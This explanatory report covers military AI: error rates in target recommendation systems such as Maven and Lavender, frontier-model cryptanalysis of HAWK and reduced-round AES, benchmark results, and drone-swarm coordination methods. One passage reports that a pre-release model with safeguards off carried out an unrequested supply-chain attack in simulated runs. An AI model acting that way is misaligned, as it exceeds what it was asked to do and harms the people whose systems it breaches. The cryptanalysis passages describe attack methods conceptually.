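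The number of Maven users doubled from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. That shows demand for the system, but not that the targets were correct or worth striking. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war. Almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

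### Why most alerts for a rare target are false

Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, one of them a missile launcher. A detector is right 99 per cent of the time, for launchers and ordinary lorries alike. It will almost certainly flag the launcher, but it will also flag 1 per cent of the other 9,999 vehicles, or about 100 lorries. Only one alert in about 101 is correct. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

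P(launcher | alert) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

The detector hasn't failed. Launchers are so rare that even a small error rate among lorries produces far more false alerts than true ones.

A second sensor of the same quality then checks the flagged vehicles. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it clears 99 of the 100 lorries and almost certainly still flags the launcher. About half the remaining alerts are then correct. A third independent sensor would raise the share to about 99 per cent.

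Shared errors reduce this gain, as they did with the ship's radar and camera. Suppose 10 of the 100 lorries carry long pipes that look like a missile to both sensors. The second sensor will flag all 10 again, along with about one of the other 90, so only about 8 per cent of the remaining alerts will be correct.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented case of software recommending targets in large numbers. The Israeli military used the Gospel to recommend buildings and other sites, and Lavender to list people it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Most of what is known about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared their testimony with the Guardian. The officers had worked with the system, and their accounts are far more detailed than anything public about Maven's use in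 Iran.

The Israeli air force had run out of targets in earlier wars, and the Gospel addressed that shortage. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year and that the new system produced 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. A lecturer interviewed by NPR estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel might produce 200 in 10 to 12 days. That is roughly 50 to 120 times as many per day. The increase was large, but its size depends on what counts as a target.

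A report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the system's training data included examples of targets but none of things that analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had discarded those examples. A network trained on such data can learn little about what an innocent building looks like, and its developers have little data for measuring false alarms.

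Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men at one point. According to the officers, the military approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men were on it by mistake. A false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a system flags, so Republic World misuses the term when it calls this a 10 per cent "false positive rate". Gaza had very roughly half a million adult men, so 3,700 mistakes would be a false positive rate below 1 per cent, even with thousands of civilians on the target list.

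One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' account of Lavender's purpose, but it doesn't show how carefully people checked the names, because officers under pressure to produce targets may not follow a directive.

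### How much a human check adds

The American military also says that commanders make the final decision. Treating the reviewer as one more sensor in the launcher example can test whether that is enough. Suppose the reviewer rejects 90 per cent of false alerts and accepts 95 per cent of true ones, independently of the sensors' mistakes. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Checks before a strike | Expected true alerts | Expected false alerts | Share correct |
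|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| One sensor and a reviewer | 0.94 | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.98 | 1 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors and a reviewer | 0.93 | 0.1 | 90% |

The same reviewer leaves ten wrong targets in one case and almost none in the other, so a human check is not enough by itself. How much it protects depends on how rare real targets are and how much independent evidence the reviewer has.

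In practice, reviewers often lack that independence because they look at the same picture or database as the software. On the first day of the Iran war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 165 people. Money.bg, citing people familiar with the preliminary findings, reports that the military used outdated coordinates, although satellite images had shown the school separated from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. A reviewer who only compared the target with the database would have found a match. Investigators had not confirmed any role for AI, according to NPR text preserved in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*.

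A correct detection can also lead to a wrong strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, identifies the three men inside as farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If Shabibi's account is right, people mistook the vehicle for a threat after the software had correctly detected it.

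Review time also matters. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of the single detector's 101 alerts finishes in 34 minutes. At ten minutes each, which might allow a look at other sources, the same work takes 17 hours. In Kraus's review, an officer describes agreeing with Maven's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. These accounts cannot show how many errors got through, and quick acceptance does no harm when the labels are right.

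Supporters of Maven reply that it should be compared with people working unaided, who also make terrible mistakes. An American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians, and one member of the project argued that better software would have saved them. It might have, but Shabibi's analysis of early Maven use in Somalia found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm, and harm rose after its introduction. Maven may not have caused that rise, since the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

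Armed forces could directly measure how well reviewers catch false targets. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray queue and record how many their screeners catch. A targeting cell could do the same with known false targets in exercises, and compare reviewers who see only the software's picture with reviewers who also have a separate source.

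## Breaking and strengthening encryption

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that a frontier model could find new mathematical weaknesses in encryption and digital signatures, although neither of their two main results affects a system in use. Frontier models can also find mistakes in cryptographic software, which for now give attackers an easier way in.

### Ciphers, keys and signatures

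Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and restore a message, so the sender and receiver must both have the key beforehand. The most widely used method, or cipher, is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001.

Public-key encryption lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Each user has a pair of keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The method is slow, so most systems use it only to agree on a symmetric key, then encrypt the traffic with a cipher such as AES.

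The sender digitally signs a message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the message is genuine and unaltered. An opponent who could forge signatures could send false orders or install their own software on a drone.

Public-key schemes depend on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a 600-digit product in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard, but cryptographers trust them because many capable people have tried to solve them and failed.

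### Why more computing power doesn't help

The smallest version of AES has a 128-bit key, which allows 2^128 different keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe, and a million such machines would need about 10 million years.

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking it. If the best attack takes 2^100 steps, the scheme has 100 bits of security. A computer a thousand times faster offsets only about 10 of those bits. A state with the world's largest data centres therefore gains almost nothing by guessing keys, and AI doesn't change that. To break the encryption, the state has to find a shortcut in the mathematics or a way around it.

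### Four ways to read protected traffic

An attacker who can't guess the key has four other options:

- A mathematical break exploits the design of the scheme itself. It exposes every system that uses the scheme, and no software patch can repair it. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a NIST standard, with an attack that took about an hour.
- A software flaw exploits a mistake in the program that carries out the scheme. The Heartbleed bug, which became public in 2014, let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its private keys. The mathematics was sound, and a patch fixed the program.
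- Theft of keys or access to a device avoids the encryption altogether. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. An intruder on a headquarters computer can simply read what its user reads.
- Storage postpones the problem. An intelligence service records encrypted traffic today and waits for a better method, such as a quantum computer. American codebreakers recorded Soviet telegrams in the 1940s and were still decrypting some of them decades later.

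Frontier models currently help most with software flaws and access to devices. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2026 evaluations that the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks without help was growing faster than before. In September, it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards turned off, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust, so it can give an intruder access to a device even if the device's encryption is flawless. However, a defended military network may be much harder to enter than a simulated one.

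Cryptographic software has flaws of its own. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public, found exploitable mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. The libraries included OpenSSL and wolfSSL, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an analysis by a consultant on quantum security. An attacker who knows of such a flaw needs no new mathematics and can test within minutes whether the attack works.

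### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. In May 2026, NIST advanced nine schemes to the third round of its competition for additional signatures, and HAWK was the only lattice-based one, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that one of its researchers had developed with Mythos Preview.

A lattice is a regular grid of points. The smaller version of HAWK that its designers proposed for use has a lattice with 1,024 dimensions. A set of arrows called a basis describes the grid, and many different bases describe the same grid. HAWK's private key is a basis of short arrows. The public key gives the lengths of these arrows and the angles between them, but not the arrows themselves. To forge signatures, an attacker has to find a basis with these lengths and angles. In two dimensions, a person could do this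 with pencil and paper. In many dimensions, it amounts to finding the shortest arrows in a lattice, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the lattice, meaning a way to map it onto itself, could reduce the problem to half its size or less. They knew of no such symmetry that threatened HAWK, but Mythos Preview has since found one. Straznickas and Weis explain in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that earlier attacks on this kind of problem used complex conjugation, one symmetry of the number system from which HAWK's lattice is built. The new attack uses another, which replaces a basic element of that system, ζ, with −ζ. The attacker can compute a smaller lattice from the public key alone. A shortest arrow in that lattice reveals the symmetry,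 which the attacker can then use to recover a working key. For HAWK-512, using the symmetry reduces the largest search from 513 dimensions to 257 with the same search method.

The figures below are the number of elementary computing steps an attack needs. The last column uses the less cautious method that HAWK's designers had applied in their own estimates, as reported in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*.

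| Version | Before | After, at most | After, by the designers' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 2^147 |

Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's key strength. That fits the last column, but by the more cautious count HAWK-512 lost 42 of its 150 bits, less than a third. The difference is large in practice. At 10^18 steps a second, 2^108 steps take about 10 million years and 2^81 take about a month. These times leave out the enormous memory such a search needs.

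The researchers ran the full attack only on HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK that the designers published as a target for attackers. The attack recovered a key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media UK's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic describes the researcher's role as project management, such as advising on software libraries and how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

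HAWK left NIST's competition on 29 July, one day after the attack was published, as *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) notes. Its designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but small keys were one of its main attractions. The attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general. *Beyond LWE* (2026) points out that it exploits HAWK's particular algebraic structure, not the general problem behind it, and Straznickas and Weis found that it does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme NIST is standardising.

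### The attack on seven-round AES

AES-128 encrypts a block of 16 bytes in ten rounds. In almost every round, it replaces each byte with another from a fixed table called the S-box, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with part of the key. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

The best earlier attack on seven rounds at this level of data came from Derbez, Fouque and Jean, in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, in 2013. It works from both ends towards the middle:

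1. The attacker calculates in advance a huge table of the patterns that the middle rounds can produce.
2. He gets the target to encrypt messages of his choice under the secret key.
3. He guesses a few bytes of the key, enough to undo the outer rounds for those messages.
4. He looks up the resulting pattern in the table. If it is there, the guess is probably right, and if not, he tries another.

The 2013 attack had to guess nine key bytes. Mythos Preview found a way to avoid guessing one of them, which leaves 256 times fewer guesses to check because a byte has 256 possible values. The new method compares a fingerprint of each pattern, and this fingerprint stays the same whatever the missing byte is. Nasr and Carlini show in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the S-box is regular enough that, after some algebra, the effect of the missing byte is to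 multiply every value by s² and then add s, where s is unknown.

An example with ordinary numbers shows how to cancel this. If s is 2, multiplying the values 2, 5 and 11 by 4 and adding 2 gives 10, 22 and 46. The ratio of the differences is 2 both before the change, (11 − 5) / (5 − 2), and after it, (46 − 22) / (22 − 10), because subtraction removes the added number and division removes the multiplier. AES uses a special arithmetic for bytes, and the attacker doesn't know the order of the values, so the real fingerprint uses sums over all of them. Computing those sums naively would take more time than skipping the guess saves. The model also found shortcuts that reduced the work per fingerprint from about 2^19 table lookups to about 2^8.6.

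Altogether, the running time falls from 2^99 encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how the steps are counted. Anthropic's claim of a 200- to 800-fold speed-up comes from these figures. When Nasr and Carlini timed the main components on a real computer, the gain was about 360-fold, or about 115-fold when they applied the new shortcuts to the 2013 attack too.

This result also cost about $100,000, but people played a different role. A researcher chose the target and built software that let the model propose and test ideas. The first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find in the world's most-studied block cipher. The researcher told the model to look for new attacks, then sent three substantive prompts in the days before it found the fingerprint, mostly telling it not to settle for easy targets. By the time the model had refined the attack, it had produced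 a billion tokens, or fragments of text.

Checking the attack took much longer. Nobody can run 2^89 steps, so Nasr and Carlini spent several hundred hours testing it piece by piece. On a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, the full attack recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES, they gave the program two pieces of help that an attacker wouldn't have, and it recovered 50 keys out of 50. These tests are good evidence that the method finds the right key, but the total running time has only been calculated.

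### Why full AES is still secure

The new attack needs the target to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, as many as the old one. At 10^18 messages a second, that would take about 1.3 million years. The attacker's own computing would take between 24 and 104 years at the same speed, down from 20,000, but the attacker would spend almost all the time waiting for data. A second version of the attack balances data, time and memory, and cuts the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3, about a 6.5-fold reduction.

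*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best known attacks on AES at roughly 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven, so the sixth round adds 24 bits of work and the seventh adds 60. A gain of 8 to 10 bits is therefore small compared with the extra work of attacking one more round, and the full cipher has three more rounds than the seven covered here. The best attacks on all ten rounds save only about two bits of work over trying every key.

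Even a gain of 10 bits on the full cipher would leave 2^118 steps, or about 10 billion years of work at 10^18 steps per second. A practical attack would have to remove 40 or 50 bits, which would probably require a new kind of method.

Attacks on some weaker targets have gone further. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found an attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer against 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack needed 2^86 steps. Anthropic had not published the details when it announced the result, but an attack that can be run to completion is easier to trust than a purely theoretical one.

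### Testing models on 191 schemes

The HAWK and AES results are two successes a company chose to publish, so they don't show how often models fail. *CryptanalysisBench* gives a broader picture. In each of its 191 tasks, a model receives the source code of a cryptographic scheme and a precise goal, such as recovering the key or forging a message. A separate program holds the secrets and responds only to queries that a real attacker could make. The model must submit a script that also works with new keys. If random guessing would succeed half the time, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds.

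Tier 1 has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 has 142 schemes for which the researchers mostly found no such attacks, and tests them at full strength and in three weakened versions. A third tier, the challenge set, contains reduced-round versions of seven production ciphers, such as seven-round AES, which people have broken only in theory. Fluri and colleagues describe the challenge set as far from solved and give no separate scores for it in their main results. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a model solved at least once in two attempts of two hours each.

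| Tasks | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

The five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, but only two of these had a real flaw in the design. Ten had programming errors in the sample code, and the other two had specifications that left out a necessary safeguard.

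Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found a flaw in SpoC, a scheme that encrypts and authenticates messages on small devices. When a message is empty, one version of SpoC skips a scrambling step, which lets an attacker work out the whole 128-bit key by comparing two replies. Mythos 5 also found a flaw in KINDI, a public-key scheme. KINDI's designers had left out a common protection because they believed they had proved it unnecessary, but Mythos 5 found that their proof was wrong. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, neither flaw had been published before. Neither scheme became a standard.

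The models' success in Tier 1 may partly reflect memory, since their training data probably included descriptions of those attacks. To test this, the researchers used AIMer, a signature scheme whose core another team had broken in a paper published in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Several models recovered the secret by a simpler method when they could collect plenty of data. None reproduced the stronger published method or succeeded with the smallest amounts of data. This suggests that the models can work out some attacks for themselves but fall short of the best human work on a new problem.

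Many attempts failed because the model found the weakness but ran out of time to write and run the attack. With 16 hours per task, Mythos 5 solved 47 of the 49 Tier 1 tasks, up from 42. Model generation also mattered, as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only nine. Three of the study's eight authors work at Anthropic, which made three of the five models, but the automatic checks leave little room for favouritism. The scores may understate what the best models can do, because safeguards blocked the tests on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.

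### How cryptographers read the results

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the HAWK result matters much more than the AES one. HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard, and the attack used tools that specialists already had but nobody had applied thoroughly enough. Models can do large amounts of that work.

Green expects symmetric ciphers to hold up better than public-key schemes. Designers of symmetric ciphers can add messy operations until no useful structure remains. A public-key scheme needs structure because the private key has to undo what the public key does, and mathematical attacks exploit that structure. People have found only a few suitable problems for public-key schemes, and too few experts have studied them to rule out better attacks. The July results fit this view, since the attack on the public-key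 scheme ended its candidacy while the attack on the symmetric cipher had no practical effect.

He also argues that the timing is close to ideal for defenders. Governments and companies are replacing their old public-key schemes anyway, so a flaw found now can still keep a bad scheme out of the standards. HAWK is an example. The argument is weaker for schemes that are already standards. If a model found a serious flaw in one of those after years of installation, the replacement would have to start again.

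*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* argues that ciphers experts have barely examined, including proprietary ones in industrial and defence products, are a greater concern. They may have survived only because nobody thought breaking them was worth years of expert work, and an attack that costs $100,000 instead makes them more worthwhile targets. Its author wrote in 2025 that AI would attack software and people but "never the math", and now says this was wrong.

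The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the findings "early results" but worth watching in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Several specialists worry about the flood of claims that may follow. Models also produce convincing but incorrect attacks, and few people can tell them from real ones. On NIST's public forum, Markku-Juhani Saarinen proposed that anyone who claims an attack with AI help should supply a computer-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller version of the scheme.

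### Finding flaws first

Defenders can run the same models on their own code, with the advantage of having the source code, the design documents and permission to test. They can also repair a flaw as soon as they find it. But a patch protects only the systems that install it, and military equipment at sea or in orbit may wait months for an update. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Faster discovery therefore helps defenders only if they can also distribute repairs faster.

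Formal proofs can rule out whole classes of mistakes. An engineer states in a precise language what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms each step of the argument that it does so. Writing such proofs used to take specialists years, and language models can now do part of the work. A checked proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, however, and the 2026 results include three examples of what can go wrong:

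- KINDI's designers relied on a false step in a proof written for human readers. A proof checker would have rejected it.
- HAWK's security proof was correct, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack*, a text that Green had Claude write. It showed that forging signatures was at least as hard as a certain lattice problem, but the problem was easier than the designers had estimated.
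- Nasr and Carlini had a computer-checked proof that wrong guesses rarely match an entry in the AES attack's table. It covers the complete fingerprint, while the attack stores only the first 13 bytes to save space. For those, they rely on measurements.

### Moving to post-quantum schemes

A large enough quantum computer could use a method Peter Shor published in 1994 to factor large numbers quickly. It would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key schemes that have protected most traffic for decades. No such machine is publicly known. AES would be weakened much less, because the best quantum method for trying keys at most halves the effective key length, so a 256-bit key would still provide 128 bits of security.

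In 2024, NIST published its first three post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The July attacks don't affect any of them. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on lattice problems, so one mathematical advance could weaken both. SLH-DSA uses only hash functions, which scramble data much as symmetric ciphers do, so such an advance wouldn't weaken it.

If every public-key encryption scheme failed, users would have to share secret keys in advance again. That would be a disaster for online shopping. Armed forces would cope better, since they already deliver some keys by hand.

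Changing to new encryption is urgent even before a capable quantum computer exists, because opponents can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose military plans must stay secret for 20 years after they are sent, the change takes 8 years, and a capable quantum computer arrives in 15. An opponent who recorded everything sent before the change could then read it 5 to 13 years too early. Later upgrades can't protect messages already stored. Digital signatures are less urgent, because opponents can't use a quantum computer to forge orders until they have one. But a missile or satellite that accepts only an old type of signature may still be in service by then.

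HAWK's failure is a reason to be careful about the new schemes, but a poor reason to delay adopting them. Many systems now combine an old and a new method for agreeing on a key, so that an attacker has to break both. A flaw in the new method leaves users no worse off than with the old method alone. Building equipment that can switch algorithms also helps. The consultant's analysis reports that most organisations would need years to do so, and that some installed hardware can never switch.

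### Why a state might keep a break secret

A company that breaks an encryption scheme usually gains by publishing, but a state may gain more by staying silent, because it can read a rival's orders only until the rival changes its encryption. Britain hid its wartime success against the German Enigma machine until 1974. During the war, it sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy whose position it already knew, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft for the attack that followed.

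Codebreaking methods have also been kept secret. In 1974, IBM engineers working on an American encryption standard discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. They strengthened the standard against it and kept the reason secret at the National Security Agency's request. Academic researchers published the method about 16 years later. A lack of published attacks therefore doesn't prove that an encryption scheme is safe from every government.

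Keeping a flaw secret is also risky, because the state's own forces, companies and allies may use the same scheme. Telling them to switch may make the rival suspicious, but if the state doesn't warn them, they stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The risk depends on how often others make the same discovery. If the chance of that were 5 per cent each year, a secret would last 20 years on average, compared with two years if it were 50 per cent.

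Frontier models probably make it more likely that different groups will find weaknesses in the same design. A paper dated 17 July, 11 days before Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, described a separate, weaker attack developed with GPT-5.6. Two Claude models found the same flaw in SpoC. A break is hard to keep exclusive when several groups can buy similar models and use them to attack the same public design. It is easier to keep exclusive if the target is a secret military cipher, which few outsiders can study, or if the break requires a model only one state can use.

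The National Security Agency has to weigh breaking encryption against strengthening it, since it both reads foreign communications and protects American ones. Its tests of new frontier models may also give it early knowledge of what encryption they can break. Anthropic gave the US government advance copies of its July results, which did no harm because no deployed system was at risk. If a model broke a cipher in daily use, the same advance notice would give one government a head start over everyone else who relied on that cipher. Anthropic says that researchers, governments and industry still have to work out how to handle such a case.

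## How drone swarms coordinate

Russia and Ukraine launch drones by the thousand, but most don't coordinate with one another. In a swarm, software divides a task among the drones and divides it again if an opponent shoots some of them down. The basic methods are decades old and run on small onboard computers without a frontier model. The largest published American trials took place in 2016 and 2021, and the best-documented trials of 2026 used eight drones or fewer.

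### Many drones, scripted drones and swarms

Russia launched 7,947 Molniya and Lancet attack drones from 29 October to 4 November, more than 1,100 a day, according to Ukrainian military figures in UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya"*. Drones launched in large numbers don't necessarily form a swarm. If each has its own pilot or fixed target, losing one doesn't change what the others do. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words in the war, because people apply it to any large attack with Shahed long-range drones.

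Drones can also follow a shared plan. Global Times' *Drone light show marking 77th founding anniversary of PLA Air Force* (2026) shows 2,000 drones forming pictures over the Chinese city of Zhuhai on 1 November 2026. For displays like this, software normally calculates every path in advance, and the drones keep time by a common clock. If one drops out, it leaves a gap in the picture.

In a swarm, the drones adjust to one another in flight. In a 2026 statement from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of the British Army described true swarms as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups". A simple test is to remove one drone and see whether the others change what they are doing.

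### Rules for spacing and direction

In 1987, the computer-graphics researcher Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds can fly as a flock with no leader or overall plan if each bird follows three rules. Each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the average speed and direction of those nearby, and moves towards their average position.

Drone software can use the same rules, but a real drone's position estimate is never exact. Suppose each drone's position error along a line is independent and has a standard deviation of 3 metres. The error in the distance between two drones then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 metres. A planned gap of 10 metres is only 2.4 times that, so in a large group some pairs would come dangerously close. When satellite navigation fails and the errors grow, the drones have to spread out or measure the distance to their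 neighbours directly.

### Why drones exchange messages locally

If every drone in a group of 100 exchanged messages with every other, the group would need 4,950 links (100 × 99 / 2, since each link joins two drones), compared with 300 (100 × 6 / 2) if each exchanged messages with only six others. Adding one more drone would require 100 new links in the fully connected group but only a few in the other. Since the drones share a limited band of radio frequencies, the number of links limits how large the group can grow.

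The drawback is delay. A message might need about ten relays to cross a group of 100 drones, and some of its contents may be out of date when it arrives.

Drones can still reach agreement this way by averaging. Suppose four drones estimate how far a lorry is from a road junction. They form a ring, so drone 1 exchanges estimates with drones 2 and 4 but never with drone 3. In each round, every drone replaces its estimate with the average of its own and its two neighbours' estimates:

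| Estimate in metres | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1,030 | 1,040 |
| After one round | 1,023 | 1,020 | 1,030 | 1,027 |
| After two rounds | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1,026 | 1,027 |

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks to a third of its size each round, from 30 metres to 10 and then to about 3. All four estimates approach 1,025 metres, the average of the original ones.

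The method is vulnerable to a drone that never updates its estimate. If a fault made drone 4 send 1,040 forever, the other three drones' estimates would gradually move to 1,040. The averaged estimates also share errors, so software that treats them as four independent sightings will overstate their combined accuracy, as in the earlier example of the radar and the camera.

### Dividing the work by bidding

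Two drones have to search two areas, and each takes one. Their search times in minutes are:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 |
| Drone B | 3 | 9 |

Taking the quickest pairing first sends A north for 2 minutes and leaves B to search the south for 9, a total of 11. The best assignment sends A south and B north, which cuts the total to 6 minutes and finishes the search in 3 minutes instead of 9. The quickest-first rule fails because it doesn't account for how long B takes in the south.

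Dimitri Bertsekas published a bidding method in 1979 that takes this into account. Both areas start with a price of zero. A drone without an area adds each price to its own search time and claims the area with the lower sum. It then raises that area's price by the difference between the two sums plus a small step, here 0.1 minutes.

1. Drone A compares 2 for the north with 3 for the south. It claims the north and raises its price to 1.1.
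2. Drone B compares 3 + 1.1 = 4.1 for the north with 9 for the south. It takes the north from A and raises its price by 5, to 6.1.
3. Drone A now compares 2 + 6.1 = 8.1 for the north with 3 for the south. It claims the south, and the bidding ends at 6 minutes.

After B's bid, the price of the north reflects how much B would lose by going elsewhere. The final total can exceed the minimum by at most 0.2 minutes, which is the number of drones times the step. Because all the times are whole minutes, the final total must equal the minimum.

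An auction normally needs an auctioneer, which a swarm could lose. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-robot Task Allocation for Multi-object Transportation with Infeasible Tasks* (2024) credits Choi and colleagues with a 2009 method in which the bidders agree on the winners among themselves. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes how such methods work. Each robot keeps a table of the highest bid and the winner for every task. It sends changed entries to its neighbours, which pass them on. A higher bid replaces a lower one, and a fixed rule settles ties.

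In the more advanced version, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, each robot bids on a route with several tasks. If another robot outbids it on one task, it gives up that task and every later one on the route, because it calculated their value assuming it would do the lost task first. It then moves to its next best task, as *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) explains.

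These methods don't raise prices as Bertsekas's does. In the two-drone example, A's 2 minutes would remain the best bid for the north, so the result would be 11 minutes. According to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), the bundle algorithm guarantees that no two robots end up with the same task. It doesn't guarantee the shortest total time. Even the guarantee against duplicate tasks has a condition, as *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022) notes that the original algorithm relies on each extra task being worth less to a robot the more tasks it already has. Two neighbouring areas can break this condition, since a drone that searches one can reach the other quickly. The grouping method addresses such cases by letting robots bid on clusters of nearby tasks.

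### When a drone drops out

Each drone regularly sends a short signal to its neighbours. If the signals stop for long enough, the neighbours' software can release the missing drone's tasks for new bids. If drone B crashes on its way north, drone A finishes the south in 3 minutes and then searches the north in 2. The search takes 5 minutes plus the flight between the areas, instead of 3.

The software can't easily tell a crashed drone from a jammed one. If B has only lost its radio, both drones will search the north. In a search, this only wastes time, but in an attack two drones might hit the same target and leave another untouched. *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compares four rules for repairing a plan. One releases the lost task and everything that depends on it, while another drops only the lost task and recalculates the rest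 of the route.

Some methods avoid fixed assignments. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), an operator marks important areas on a map, and each drone steers so that the time the group spends over each area matches its importance. If the drones lose contact, each continues alone, so the group does no worse than a single drone would.

### Perdix and OFFSET

In October 2016, three American F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The drones withstood ejection at Mach 0.6 and −10°C. *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration* says the drones made decisions collectively, changed formation and showed "self-healing". According to the Czech site Centrum.cz, "self-healing" means that the remaining drones rearrange themselves when one is lost.

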